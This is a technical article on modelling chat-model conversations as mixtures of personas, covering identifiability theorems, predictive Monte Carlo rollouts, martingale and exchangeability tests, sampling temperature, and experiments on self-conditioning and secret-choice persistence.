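$$\sum_i d_i\, p_i^{\,j} = 0 \quad \text{for } j = 0, 1, \ldots, 2K-1.$$

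These are $2K$ linear equations in at most $2K$ unknown differences. The coefficients form a Vandermonde matrix, so the solution is unique when all the $p_i$ are different. That solution is $d_i = 0$ for every $i$, so the two mixtures are the same.

With two personas, the observer can solve the equations directly. The two chances of A are the roots of $p^2 - sp + t = 0$, where

$$s = \frac{M_3 - M_1 M_2}{M_2 - M_1^2}, \qquad t = sM_1 - M_2.$$

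For the first mixture in the table, $s = 0.16/0.16 = 1$ and $t = 0.09$, so the roots are 0.9 and 0.1. The overall share of A is 0.5, halfway between them, so the weights are equal.

The general theorem holds however the personas behave and for any kind of reply, including long texts. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) proved in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* that groups of $2K - 1$ observations identify any mixture of $K$ distributions, provided that the observations in each group come independently from the same distribution. They also showed that some mixtures need groups this large. Teicher proved a version for the case with only two kinds of reply in 1963.

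"Identify" here means that no other mixture with $K$ or fewer personas fits equally well. A larger mixture might, as the third one in the table does for three turns. *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2016) showed that one more turn rules out larger mixtures too. If the true mixture has $K$ personas, no other mixture of any size gives the same distribution over groups of $2K$ turns.

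These theorems assume unlimited conversations, and a real sample may be too small to recover the mixture. The denominator in the formula for $s$ is the variance between personas. If the two personas answered A 55 and 45 per cent of the time, that variance would be only 0.0025. An estimate from 1,000 conversations of three turns would have a standard error of about 0.005, so the observer could hardly tell whether there were two personas at all. With 100 turns in each conversation, the standard error would fall to about 0.0002. Extra turns are therefore useful well beyond the theorem's minimum length.

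### When fewer turns are enough

The worst case requires $2K - 1$ turns, but most mixtures of personas with rich replies should need fewer. Personas are *linearly independent* if no persona's reply distribution is a weighted combination of the others', with negative weights allowed. Vandermeulen and Scott showed that if the personas are linearly independent, three turns identify the mixture, however many personas it has, and four turns rule out every other mixture.

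Two turns are enough under a stricter condition called *joint irreducibility*. It requires that no weighted combination of the personas' distributions is a probability distribution if any of the weights is negative. This holds, for example, if each persona sometimes gives a kind of reply that no other persona ever gives.

The third mixture in the table violates both conditions, because the persona that answers A half the time is an exact average of the other two. With only two kinds of reply, at most two personas can be linearly independent. An observer who reduces each long reply to "polite" or "rude" therefore discards much of the information that could separate the personas, and may need many more turns.

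Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, covered the cases in between. If every set of $k$ personas is linearly independent, it is enough to have

$$m \geq \frac{2K - 1}{k - 1}$$

turns per conversation. Suppose there are 20 personas and the observer sorts replies into five categories. If the personas' reply distributions vary freely, rather than being exact blends of each other, any five of them will be linearly independent with probability one. Ten turns are then enough, compared with 39 in the worst case.

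| Condition on the personas | Turns that identify the mixture among those with at most $K$ personas | Turns that rule out every other mixture |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2K - 1$ | $2K$ |
| Linearly independent | 3 | 4 |
| Jointly irreducible | 2 | 2 |

An observer also needs a way to calculate the personas from the data. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott, 2020) gives a method for observations that are lists of numbers. The method builds each component's distribution from smooth bumps centred on the observed points, then adjusts the size of the bumps and the weights of the components to fit the distribution of whole groups. As the number of groups grows, the estimates converge to the true weights and components if the mixture is identifiable and the number of components is known. Ritchie and colleagues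 call the $2K - 1$ bound "probably pessimistic" in practice and tested their method on pairs, including pairs of words from tweets. To use it on conversations, an observer would first have to turn each reply into a short list of numbers, because the method becomes unstable with long ones.

All these results assume that turns are independent given the persona. A model with a single persona could instead give A or B with equal chance at first and then repeat its previous answer 82 per cent of the time. Its pairs of consecutive turns would have exactly the same probabilities as those of the model with two personas. The order of replies over three turns distinguishes the two models. The self-repeating persona gives A-A-B with probability 0.074 and A-B-A with probability 0.016, while the mixture gives each with probability 0.045.

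### Predictive Monte Carlo

In a conversation of 100 turns, a persona that answers A with probability 0.9 will do so about 90 times, and one with probability 0.1 about 10 times. A histogram of the share of A answers across many such conversations has two separate peaks. The position of each peak estimates how often that persona answers A, and the share of conversations in the peak estimates the persona's weight in the mixture. The observer doesn't have to choose the number of personas in advance. If the personas form a continuous range, the histogram shows a smooth curve instead of separate peaks.

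This is the idea behind *predictive Monte Carlo*, which Fortini and Petrone introduced in 2020. It works as follows:

1. Choose a starting text, which may be empty.
2. Have the model generate a long continuation, called a *rollout*, adding each reply to the context before generating the next.
3. Calculate the share of each kind of reply in the completed sequence, including any replies in the starting text.
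4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times from the same starting text, with new random choices each time.

Each rollout gives one set of shares, and the observer treats the collection as draws from the model's own distribution over personas. De Finetti's theorem justifies this if the model's replies are exchangeable, because the long-run shares in a rollout then reveal the reply distribution behind it. Rollouts from an empty starting text give the mixture weights, while rollouts from a text with earlier replies give the in-context posterior at that point. Battiston and Cappello (2025) note in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* that, for exchangeable sequences, this method gives exactly the ordinary Bayesian posterior in the limit of infinitely long rollouts.

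Real rollouts are finite, which blurs the histogram. With 100 turns, a persona that answers A half the time produces shares of A centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so personas with chances of 0.45 and 0.55 would merge into one broad peak. With 1,000 turns, the standard deviation falls to 0.016 and the two peaks separate. The precision of the weights depends instead on the number of rollouts, in line with Wei and Nguyen's rates.

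With a chat model, the user's repeated request comes between the replies, so the model doesn't generate the whole sequence. In principle, the method still works as long as the requests carry no information about the persona.

### Regenerating from the middle of a conversation

Many chat programs let a user return to an earlier point in a conversation and generate a different continuation. If the user does this many times from the same point and lets each branch continue, the result is predictive Monte Carlo with a shared prefix. The branches are independent given the prefix, but they all start with the evidence in it.

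In the running example, a prefix of three A answers lowers the variable persona's weight from 1/2 to 1/9. Of 900 long branches from that point, about 100 will settle at half B answers, and the rest will never contain a B. An observer who mistook these branches for fresh conversations would badly underestimate how often the model starts with the variable persona.

If the observer knows how both personas behave, Bayes' rule can correct for the prefix. In the branches, the odds of the variable persona are 1 to 8. Three A answers are one-eighth as likely under the variable persona as under the steady one, so the odds before the prefix were 1 to 1. The observer can learn much more about the starting weights by regenerating than by reading a single conversation to its end, because each branch is a new draw from the personas still possible after the prefix. This correction works only if the model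 updates as an ideal mixture does and more than one persona is still possible after the prefix. If the prefix contains a B, every branch has the variable persona, so extra branches add no evidence about the starting weights.

Each branch also has to run for several turns. Regenerating only the last reply, as in Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions, lets us estimate the average reply at that point but not the mixture of personas that produces it.

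Kang and colleagues describe this branching in simulations of people. If a prompt gives only a few facts about a person, two runs may add facts that contradict each other. They argue that this happens because the prompt fits many people and each run has moved towards a different group of them, so it is not a model error. To continue with one of these people, the experimenter has to add the new facts to the context. A prompt that contains a long life story fits fewer people from the start.

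Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, used resampling from a shared prefix to test whether a language model suits a task. Their prefix is a set of worked examples, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. The model extends this set with examples of its own, and each extended set stands in for one possible explanation of the data. The test then generates new data from each extended set and checks whether held-out real examples fit the explanation about as well as the generated data do. Jesson and colleagues proved that, with infinitely long extensions and under standard conditions, using an extended set is equivalent to drawing the explanation directly from the model's posterior.

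### Tests on small transformers

In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (July 2026), Aswadi, Ma and Wei tested predictive Monte Carlo on networks for which they knew the right answer. They had chosen the distribution of hidden tasks in the training data, so they could compare it with what the method recovered. *Bayes-filtered transformer* is their term for the artificial class of models described earlier.

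Their simplest network learned from sequences of zeros and ones. Each training sequence had its own chance of a one, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 (the Beta(1,1) distribution). They generated 1,000 rollouts of 450 steps from an empty prompt, and the histogram of the share of ones in each rollout was close to flat, matching the training distribution. They then generated 1,000 rollouts from a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros. The shares closely followed the posterior given by Bayes' rule, Beta(6,28), which has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. They repeated the test with eight other prompts of the same length.

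Baker and colleagues ran a similar check with 5,000 rollouts of 2,000 steps each. They also applied the procedure to the exact Bayesian prediction rule, without a network, to separate the method's sampling error from the network's errors.

Aswadi and colleagues then studied three richer families of tasks. In *balls and urns*, the hidden task is a set of probabilities for 12 outcomes, and each outcome's share of the rollout estimates its probability. In *linear regression*, the task is a list of eight coefficients that relate an input to a noisy response. The experimenters supply a random input at each step, the network generates the response, and ordinary least squares estimates the coefficients from the completed rollout. In *Markov chains*, the next state depends on the current one, and the task is a table of probabilities for moving between ten states.

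| Family | Rollouts from an empty prompt | Rollouts from each non-empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | 1,024 of 255 steps | 100 of 239 steps, after 16 draws |
| Linear regression | 3,000 of 56 steps | 100 of 56 steps, after 8 input-response pairs |
| Markov chains | 1,024 of 400 steps | 128 of 400 steps, after 8 states |

The Markov family matters for conversations because it lets a persona react to its previous reply, as the self-repeating persona above does. These sequences are not exchangeable, so de Finetti's theorem does not apply, but Diaconis and Freedman proved a similar theorem. If the probability of a sequence depends only on its first state and the number of moves between each pair of states, and if every state keeps recurring, then the sequence is a mixture of Markov chains. The observer can recover the mixture by counting moves between states instead of single replies.

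In these experiments, each network learned from a fixed number of equally weighted tasks, which resembles a model with a fixed number of personas. With eight urns, the rollouts from an empty prompt matched the eight urns in the training data, not the broad distribution the experimenters had drawn them from. Prompts generated from one of the training urns gave the correct posterior over the eight. The method also recovered the starting mixture for eight regression tasks and, less closely, for four Markov chains.

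The recovered mixture did not always match the training mixture. When there were many training tasks, the networks behaved as if tasks could come from anywhere in the broad distribution, although the exact list of training tasks would have predicted the training data better. With 32 urns or regression tasks, a network behaved this way early in training and later specialised in its list. If language models treat characters similarly, their mixtures may include characters that never appeared in the training data. In the urn experiments, the shift from the list to the broad distribution was visible in rollouts but not in comparisons of next-step predictions on the same 16-draw prompts.

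When a regression prompt came from a task outside the training list, recovery failed or at least gave an unexplained answer. The rollouts matched neither the posterior over the training tasks nor the posterior under the broad distribution. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network was really using some third posterior or the method had failed.

The match may be looser for Markov chains for several reasons. A table of moves between ten states has 90 free parameters, compared with 11 for an urn, but the network used for the chains was no larger. The reference posterior was also slightly inaccurate because it ignored the information in the first state of each prompt.

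The method can break down because a trained network only approximates the ideal mixture. The shares in each rollout must converge, and they are certain to if the model's predictions are exchangeable or form a martingale, meaning that they stay constant on average as the rollout grows. Weaker conditions let the average prediction drift as long as the drift shrinks to zero. Aswadi and colleagues didn't verify any of these conditions for their networks and relied on agreement with the known answers. In earlier tests that they review, TabPFN, a transformer for analysing tables of data, failed the martingale condition and one of the weaker ones, though its rollouts still gave stable results. Tests of another weak condition on TabPFN have been inconclusive because they require so many samples.

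Building a network that ignores the order of its context isn't enough. In an example from Mittal and colleagues, each value in a sequence is 0 or 1. The first two values are independent, and each is 0 with probability 1/3. The third is 0 with probability equal to the average of the first two. Swapping the first two values doesn't change the probabilities for the third, but the overall chance of a 0 rises from 1/3 at the second step to 2/3 at the third.

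### Large chat models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt to recover a large chat model's persona weights with predictive Monte Carlo. Aswadi and colleagues write that it is unknown whether the method transfers directly to large language models. Finding out at the scale of their first test would take 450,000 replies, from 1,000 rollouts of 450 turns each.

The nearest experiment is in *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which had the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice quiz question many times in one sequence. Each answer was a single letter, so the researchers could calculate the model's exact probability for each option at every step. Averaged over many sequences, these probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then became stable, whereas an ideal mixture's average would be stable from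 the start. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. Their instructions also asked for a list of answers and included an example of a varied list, so the model may have been imitating a random list rather than answering afresh each time.

They reduced the early drift by *seeding* each rollout, that is, putting five answers from separate fresh contexts into its prompt. This may help with quiz questions, but it would distort a measurement of personas, because the seeds can come from different personas. In the running example, five fresh answers include at least one B with probability $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76 per cent, and a single B in the context rules out the steady persona. Seeded rollouts would therefore give the variable persona an average weight of 0.77 instead of 0.5. Discarding the early turns instead of seeding would avoid this distortion,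 but the result would still include any change in the weights during those turns.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) estimated the preferences of small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models without rollouts, using the probabilities the models gave to a fixed set of answers. In one test, they showed the models random strings of letters and asked how far each string had been shifted along the alphabet. The strings contained no evidence for any of the 26 possible shifts, but each model had its own uneven preferences among them. The method combines the probabilities of single answers over many prompts, after adjusting for the evidence in each prompt. It therefore estimates something close to an average reply distribution, and can't distinguish a model with one mildly biased persona from a mixture of personas with strong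 and opposite biases.

Rollouts could make that distinction, but tuned models may not have much of a mixture to recover. If they have one trained voice, as Kang and colleagues argue, most rollouts from a chat model would fall into a single peak, and the raw pre-trained model would be a better place to look for several peaks. A single peak would still be evidence about common personas, but 1,000 rollouts could easily miss a persona with a weight of one in 10,000.

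As an intermediate step, Aswadi and colleagues suggest training a small transformer on a known mixture of behavioural personas. Experimenters could then expose it to examples of bad behaviour and use rollouts to track the mixture weights before, during and after. They propose this as a way to study emergent misalignment, because knowing the starting mixture would let experimenters check whether the recovered weights are right.

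## Where real conversations break the exchangeable model

Most calculations so far use counts of replies and ignore their order. Within one conversation, this is justified only if the model gives every ordering of the same replies the same probability. Recovering a mixture from long conversations also requires the martingale property, which means that the model's predictions don't drift on average as its own replies accumulate in the context. And the software must draw each reply from the model's probabilities without altering them. Real chat systems can break all these conditions, and the resulting errors range from negligible to total.

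### Replies that depend on earlier replies

The self-repeating persona described earlier, which repeats its previous answer 82 per cent of the time, breaks exchangeability. It gives A-A-A-B with probability 0.061 but A-A-B-A with probability 0.013, although both contain three As and one B.

Such a persona does satisfy the weaker condition in Diaconis and Freedman's theorem, which *A reversible infinite HMM using normalised random measures* (2014) calls *Markov exchangeability*. Under this condition, the probability of a sequence of replies depends only on the first reply and how many times each kind of move occurs. A-A-B-A and A-B-A-A are equally likely because both start with A and contain the moves A to A, A to B and B to A once each.

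Counting moves from one reply to the next, instead of single replies, means estimating more probabilities. With five kinds of reply, a persona without memory has 4 free probabilities, and one that reacts to its last reply has 20. Baker and colleagues define a version with longer memory. A persona that reacts to its last three replies has 500 free probabilities.

The theorem also requires every kind of reply that occurs to keep recurring. Suppose a persona answers A fifty times and then always answers B. It always produces the same sequence, which is trivially Markov exchangeable. But no mixture of Markov chains always switches at turn 51, because each reply in a Markov chain depends only on the previous one, not on how many came before.

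The length of the conversation matters too, because de Finetti's theorem holds only for infinite sequences. If a model tells its ten jokes in random order without repeating any, the turns are exchangeable, like draws from an urn without replacement, but they don't match any mixture of independent choices.

A finite exchangeable sequence is always a mixture if one allows negative weights, which is the result in the title of *Finite Partially Exchangeable Laws are Signed Mixtures of Product Laws* (2016). For the urn with one white and one black ball, the weights are 2 on a fair coin, −1/2 on a coin that always lands white, and −1/2 on a coin that always lands black. The chance of two whites is then 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0, which is correct because the urn has only one white ball. But a negative weight can't be the probability that a model starts a conversation with a given persona.

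Diaconis and Freedman (1980) bounded the error from using an ordinary mixture anyway. If $m$ turns are the beginning of an exchangeable sequence of $N$ turns with $c$ kinds of reply, some ordinary mixture gives the probability of every event in those $m$ turns to within $2cm/N$. For the first ten turns of a two-reply conversation that could continue in the same way to 1,000 turns, the error is at most 4 percentage points. If the conversation has to end after ten turns, the bound is 4, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

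### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property on the language models of the time. The property requires that

$$P(x_{n+1} = x \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n) = P(x_{n+k} = x \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

for every $k$. A forecast for a distant turn, averaged over everything the model might write in between, must equal the forecast for the next turn. In the running example, someone who has seen no replies should give B a probability of 1/4 at turn 1 and also at turn 50.

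Falck and colleagues illustrate the property with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. To decide whether to stop the trial early, an analyst has a language model invent the other 50 results many times over. If the average prediction for a patient depends on how many invented patients came first, the model's forecast has changed without any new data. They call this an *introspective hallucination*.

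Every exchangeable model has the martingale property, but some models have it without being exchangeable. For example, suppose an urn starts with one A ball and one B ball. After the first draw, we put the ball back with two more of its kind, and after every later draw with one more. The expected proportion of A balls after each draw equals the proportion before it, yet A-A-B has probability 0.075 and B-A-A has probability 0.05, which exchangeability would require to be equal. A conversation might behave like this if the first reply has more influence than later ones. Failing a test of the martingale property therefore rules out exchangeability, but a model that passes may still not be exchangeable.

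Falck and colleagues gave each model a data series and had it generate many continuations. They checked whether the average value changed along the continuations, and whether each value was related as strongly to distant later values as to the next one. They compared each result with the range that a Bayesian reference model would produce. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

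| Data | Items given | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the expected range; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| The same | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diseases, in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

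Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as the prompt grew. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule implies. They concluded that learning from the context is not Bayesian.

Falck and colleagues had expected some failures on long continuations, because small risks accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. The models they tested are now several generations old, but one result is still relevant to chat assistants. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin tosses than the larger GPT-3, and the researchers suggest that instruction tuning may be the reason.

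Drift can also come early. In the quiz experiment by Kim and colleagues, the average prediction drifted over the first five answers and then settled, whereas the coin-toss predictions were mostly sound at first and failed later. The coin-toss prompts started with 50 observations, while the quiz prompts started with no earlier answers to the question. Kim and colleagues also reduced early drift by fine-tuning models with a penalty for it, without lowering accuracy, so training can bring a model closer to the martingale property.

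### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable but argue that the useful question is how much prediction suffers. They score a prediction by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. If $b$ is the ideal Bayesian prediction and $q_g$ is the model's prediction when the examples are in order $g$, the model's average extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $b$ from $q_g$. Averaging over orders splits this into two parts:

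$$\mathbb{E}_g\, \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar{q}) + J.$$

Here $\bar{q}$ is the average of the model's predictions over all orders, and $J$ is the extra loss from using a single arbitrary order instead of this average. $J$ is never negative, and it is zero if order makes no difference.

In these tests, the total extra loss was small. After 256 random symbols, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5 7B with two possible symbols and 0.039 bits with four. Both figures were roughly half as large for the 14B model. The predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies in the prompt, most clearly after few examples, when a symbol that has not yet appeared has a raw frequency of zero.

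Chlon and colleagues traced the order effect to how a transformer encodes positions. When they kept the text and parameters of Qwen2.5 7B fixed but restarted the position numbering at each example, the variance between orders fell by a factor of about 21. On a task in which being first gave an example a special meaning, the same change raised the average loss from 0.12 to 0.66, because the task required the position information. Order often matters in this way in conversations. An apology means something different before an insult than after it, so averaging over the two orders would change the question being asked.

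Chlon and colleagues scored predictions of the next symbol in data from a known source. Their result supports using Bayes' rule to approximate the next reply after a given text. Falck and colleagues had models continue from their own output, where small errors can feed back. Their result means that a long rollout is not guaranteed to settle where an ideal mixture would.

A model with low average loss can still show noticeable order effects. By an inequality in the same paper, a model with an extra loss of 0.02 bits could give predictions that typically differ by up to 17 percentage points between two orders. An extra loss of 0.02 bits at every turn would also add up to 2 bits after 100 turns. For comparison, each A answer in the running example shifts the log odds between the personas by 1 bit.

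### Temperature

A model may compute the probabilities of an ideal mixture and still not produce its samples, because most software lets users change the probabilities before drawing a token. The *temperature* $T$ controls how random the draws are. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If A and B are single tokens, the chance of B becomes

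$$P_T(B) = \frac{P(B)^{1/T}}{P(A)^{1/T} + P(B)^{1/T}}.$$

With $w = 1/2$, the first-turn chance of B in the running example is 0.25. At $T = 0.5$, it falls to $0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.5625) = 0.10$. An observer who doubles the share of B to estimate $w$, as before, will get 0.20 instead of 0.50. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer is always A and the observer sees no sign of the variable persona.

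| Temperature | Chance of B in first turn | Naive estimate of $w$ | Share of endless conversations with any B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variable persona alone would answer B half the time at any temperature above zero, because even odds stay even. Temperature distorts the result because it acts on the average over personas. At $T = 0.5$, it favours A, the more likely reply under that average. Each A lowers the variable persona's in-context weight as usual, which makes B rarer still. Long rollouts would still fall into two groups, but only 15 per cent would have about half B, and the rest would have none. The average chance of B drifts from 10 per cent at the first turn towards 7.5 per cent, so the sampled conversation fails the martingale test even though the model updates its weights perfectly.

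For single-token replies, an observer who knows the temperature can undo the distortion by raising the observed odds to the power $T$. At $T = 0.5$, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, which recovers the original probability of 1/4. This doesn't work for longer replies, because temperature acts separately on every token. Sampling at temperature 1 is simpler.

Even then, another common setting, *top-p*, can hide a persona. It keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a limit. If the limit is 0.7, top-p keeps only A, whose probability is 0.75, so every fresh conversation begins with A and B never appears.

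### Feedback from a model's own turns

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how mistakes affect later turns. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word in a list. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models tested at this stage did the first step almost perfectly, but the best of them, Qwen3 32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

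Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too became less accurate with more errors in the history.

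A mixture that includes careless personas would show some self-conditioning, because every error in the context raises their weight. Sinha and colleagues describe the change as a drift towards a personality that makes errors. But in an ideal mixture, gains in the careful conversations would balance losses in the careless ones, so average accuracy would be the same at every turn, whereas in the experiments it fell. The smaller models were also less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 when the history contained no errors, even though such a history should have strengthened a careful persona. Long contexts must therefore reduce accuracy in some other way too.

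The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. The reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to old answers, which Sinha and colleagues suggest may explain the result. Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, weakens the tendency to continue a pattern. Removing the history also helped the models that don't reason. When earlier answers make no difference, the turns of one conversation are close to independent draws, at least for accuracy on this task.

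A single altered reply can be enough to change a model's later replies. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes a test in which Qwen3 8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a list of records and numbered each one. The model never miscounted in 20 runs of 400 records. Partway through each of 20 new runs, Serval added 10 to one number in the model's history, and the model went on counting from the wrong number every time. A persona that adds one to its previous number would do the same, so this behaviour fits a Markov model but not an exchangeable one.

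A model's earlier judgments also affect its later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of code were ready for use, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each item appeared both in a fresh context and after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, which were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split. For 15.3 per cent of the combinations of model, item and history, the most common verdict over ten runs differed from the most common one in fresh contexts. Chance would account for some of these changes, though repeated fresh verdicts on the same item agreed about 97 per cent of the time. The effect was about twice as large for items on which the model was already undecided.

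Two of Temkit's findings are compatible with the exchangeable account. Five skewed verdicts had the same effect whether they came at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end or spread throughout, so their order did not matter. The effect was also about as large after 5 turns as after 50. Temkit takes this as evidence against gradual Bayesian updating, but the effect would level off just as early in an ideal mixture if five verdicts were enough to identify the persona. Suppose a strict judge says no 90 per cent of the time and a lenient one 10 per cent. Four noes and one yes would then favour the strict judge by 729 to 1.

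The content of the histories is harder to reconcile with a mixture. Temkit built them from clear-cut items, and a correct verdict on one is little evidence of strictness, so an ideal mixture should have moved much less than this example suggests. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the software could not read a verdict in 7 per cent of the replies. On the least favourable assumption about those replies, the average effect would shrink from 0.17 to 0.03 standard deviations.

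### Choices that a model has not written down

A persona shows in most of its replies, but a secret number or word may not show until the end of a game. Luo and colleagues found that models' secret choices changed during a dialogue. Kocakir and Ugurdag found that the scores ChatGPT gave in Bulls and Cows soon fit no possible number. When they asked for the number after each of the five games, ChatGPT made one up four times and once replied that it had forgotten it.

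In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) told models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate copies of the chat whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model has a number in mind and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of yes must add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models tested, the total was below 0.05, which means those models almost always answered no.

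An ideal mixture that never commits to a number would also pass this test, because it would confirm each number with probability equal to that number's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The models that failed therefore gave answers that didn't match any probability distribution over the ten numbers, which is a worse failure than not committing.

A total near 1 can also be an accident. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09 for numbers up to 10, but 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 also raised its rate of yes from 61 to 90 per cent for the number 7 and reduced it from 12.5 to 0.5 per cent for the number 8.

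In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues asked a model to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o did so in 173. When the researchers named the object for GPT-4o at every step, it still contradicted itself in 158 games. The lack of a stored choice, which Huang and colleagues blame for the contradictions, therefore explains only a small part of them. Mistakes in comparing objects probably explain much of the rest.

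Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested commitment more directly by copying a game partway through. The model hosted Hangman, in which a player guesses a hidden word letter by letter. After four turns, the researchers asked for the word in one copy of the game. In other copies, they asked the model to confirm or deny that word and alternatives that fit the same clues. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed and deny all the others. Four open models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games.

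Baldelli and colleagues also proved that a host whose replies depend only on the visible conversation cannot both leave several words possible and guarantee consistency with one fixed word. This is compatible with the earlier proof that a mixture that never commits produces the same transcripts as one that commits at the start, because that proof is about single transcripts. Copying the game takes several draws from the same point, and a host without a fixed word can confirm different words in different copies. If exactly five words were still equally likely, an ideal mixture would pass by luck in $0.2 \times 0.8^4$, or about 8 per cent, of games.

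Storing the choice as text solves most of the problem. When the software kept the models' private reasoning from turn to turn, they passed 82 to 98 per cent of Hangman games. With a short private note rewritten at every turn, the largest model passed 100 per cent. The gains were less consistent when the models played a patient with a secret illness, and one of the four stayed near 20 per cent with every method.

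*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar contrast. When the context included a note that the secret choice was option 8, the model gave that option 99.9 per cent of its answer probability. After a model had named a choice itself, its later preference matched that choice in about 99 per cent of the copies. Text in the context is therefore enough to fix a choice, but these results don't rule out that a model could keep one without it.

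A persona trait that a conversation hasn't yet revealed may likewise still be undetermined, even after a hundred turns. Private notes create the opposite problem, because they can make the visible turns depend on each other through text the observer never sees.

### What the user adds

The running example avoids one complication by having the user make the same request every time. In a real chat, the user's words change too, and a language model treats them as evidence. After user messages $u_1, \ldots, u_m$ and replies $x_1, \ldots, x_m$, the in-context weight of persona $k$ is proportional to

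$$\pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{m} P_k(u_j \mid h_j)\, P_k(x_j \mid h_j, u_j),$$

where $h_j$ is all the text before the user's $j$-th message, and $P_k(u_j \mid h_j)$ is how likely that message would be in a conversation with persona $k$. Suppose a user opens with "You never give the same answer twice", and this is three times as likely in a conversation with the variable persona. That persona's weight rises from 1/2 to 3/4 before the model has written a word, and the chance of a B in the first reply rises from 1/4 to 3/8.

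Because of this, drift in a chat is not always a failure of Bayesian updating. Falck and colleagues' version of the martingale property for data with inputs averages over inputs that the model itself would predict, but a human user writes other things. If every user opened with that remark, the variable persona would gain weight in every conversation, even in an ideal mixture. A fair test for drift needs user messages that carry no information about the persona.

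If a user asks several kinds of question, replies to the same kind may be interchangeable, so that their order doesn't matter, but replies to different kinds are not. Zhang and colleagues call this *partial exchangeability*. An observer can then keep a separate tally for each kind of question, though all the tallies from one conversation still come from one persona.

Users also react to what they read. Suppose users in the running example leave as soon as they see a B, and otherwise stay for ten turns. Conversations with the steady persona then last ten turns, and those with the variable persona last about two. B makes up 8 per cent of all turns instead of 25. The share of conversations that contain a B is still almost exactly 1/2, so an observer who knows how the personas behave can estimate $w$ from whole conversations but not from the pooled turns.

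Text a user adds to a message can also outweigh the model's own history. In Serval's experiment with the corrupted counter, placing a reminder of the correct number before each message corrected the count within one or two steps in all 20 runs. Placing a block of irrelevant text before every record had the opposite effect, and the counter, which had been perfect without it, went wrong in every run.

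Repeating one fixed request removes most of this variation, but the model may change its reply just because the request was repeated. People who ask the same question twice are often unhappy with the first answer, and a model trained on human conversations may have learned to respond with a different one.

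## Experiments that compare fresh contexts with one conversation

The simplest check on the exchangeable model is to ask a question in many fresh contexts, ask it many times in one conversation, and compare the replies. Published results show four patterns:

| Pattern in repeated turns | Average over many conversations | Differences between conversations | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling into one kind of reply | Same as in fresh contexts | Large | Fits a persona mixture |
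| Alternating to balance earlier replies | Often different | Small | The model reacts to its own record |
| Drifting with length | Changes with turn number | Small or large | Early and late turns measure different things |
| No difference | Same as in fresh contexts | What chance alone would give | Turns count as fresh draws |

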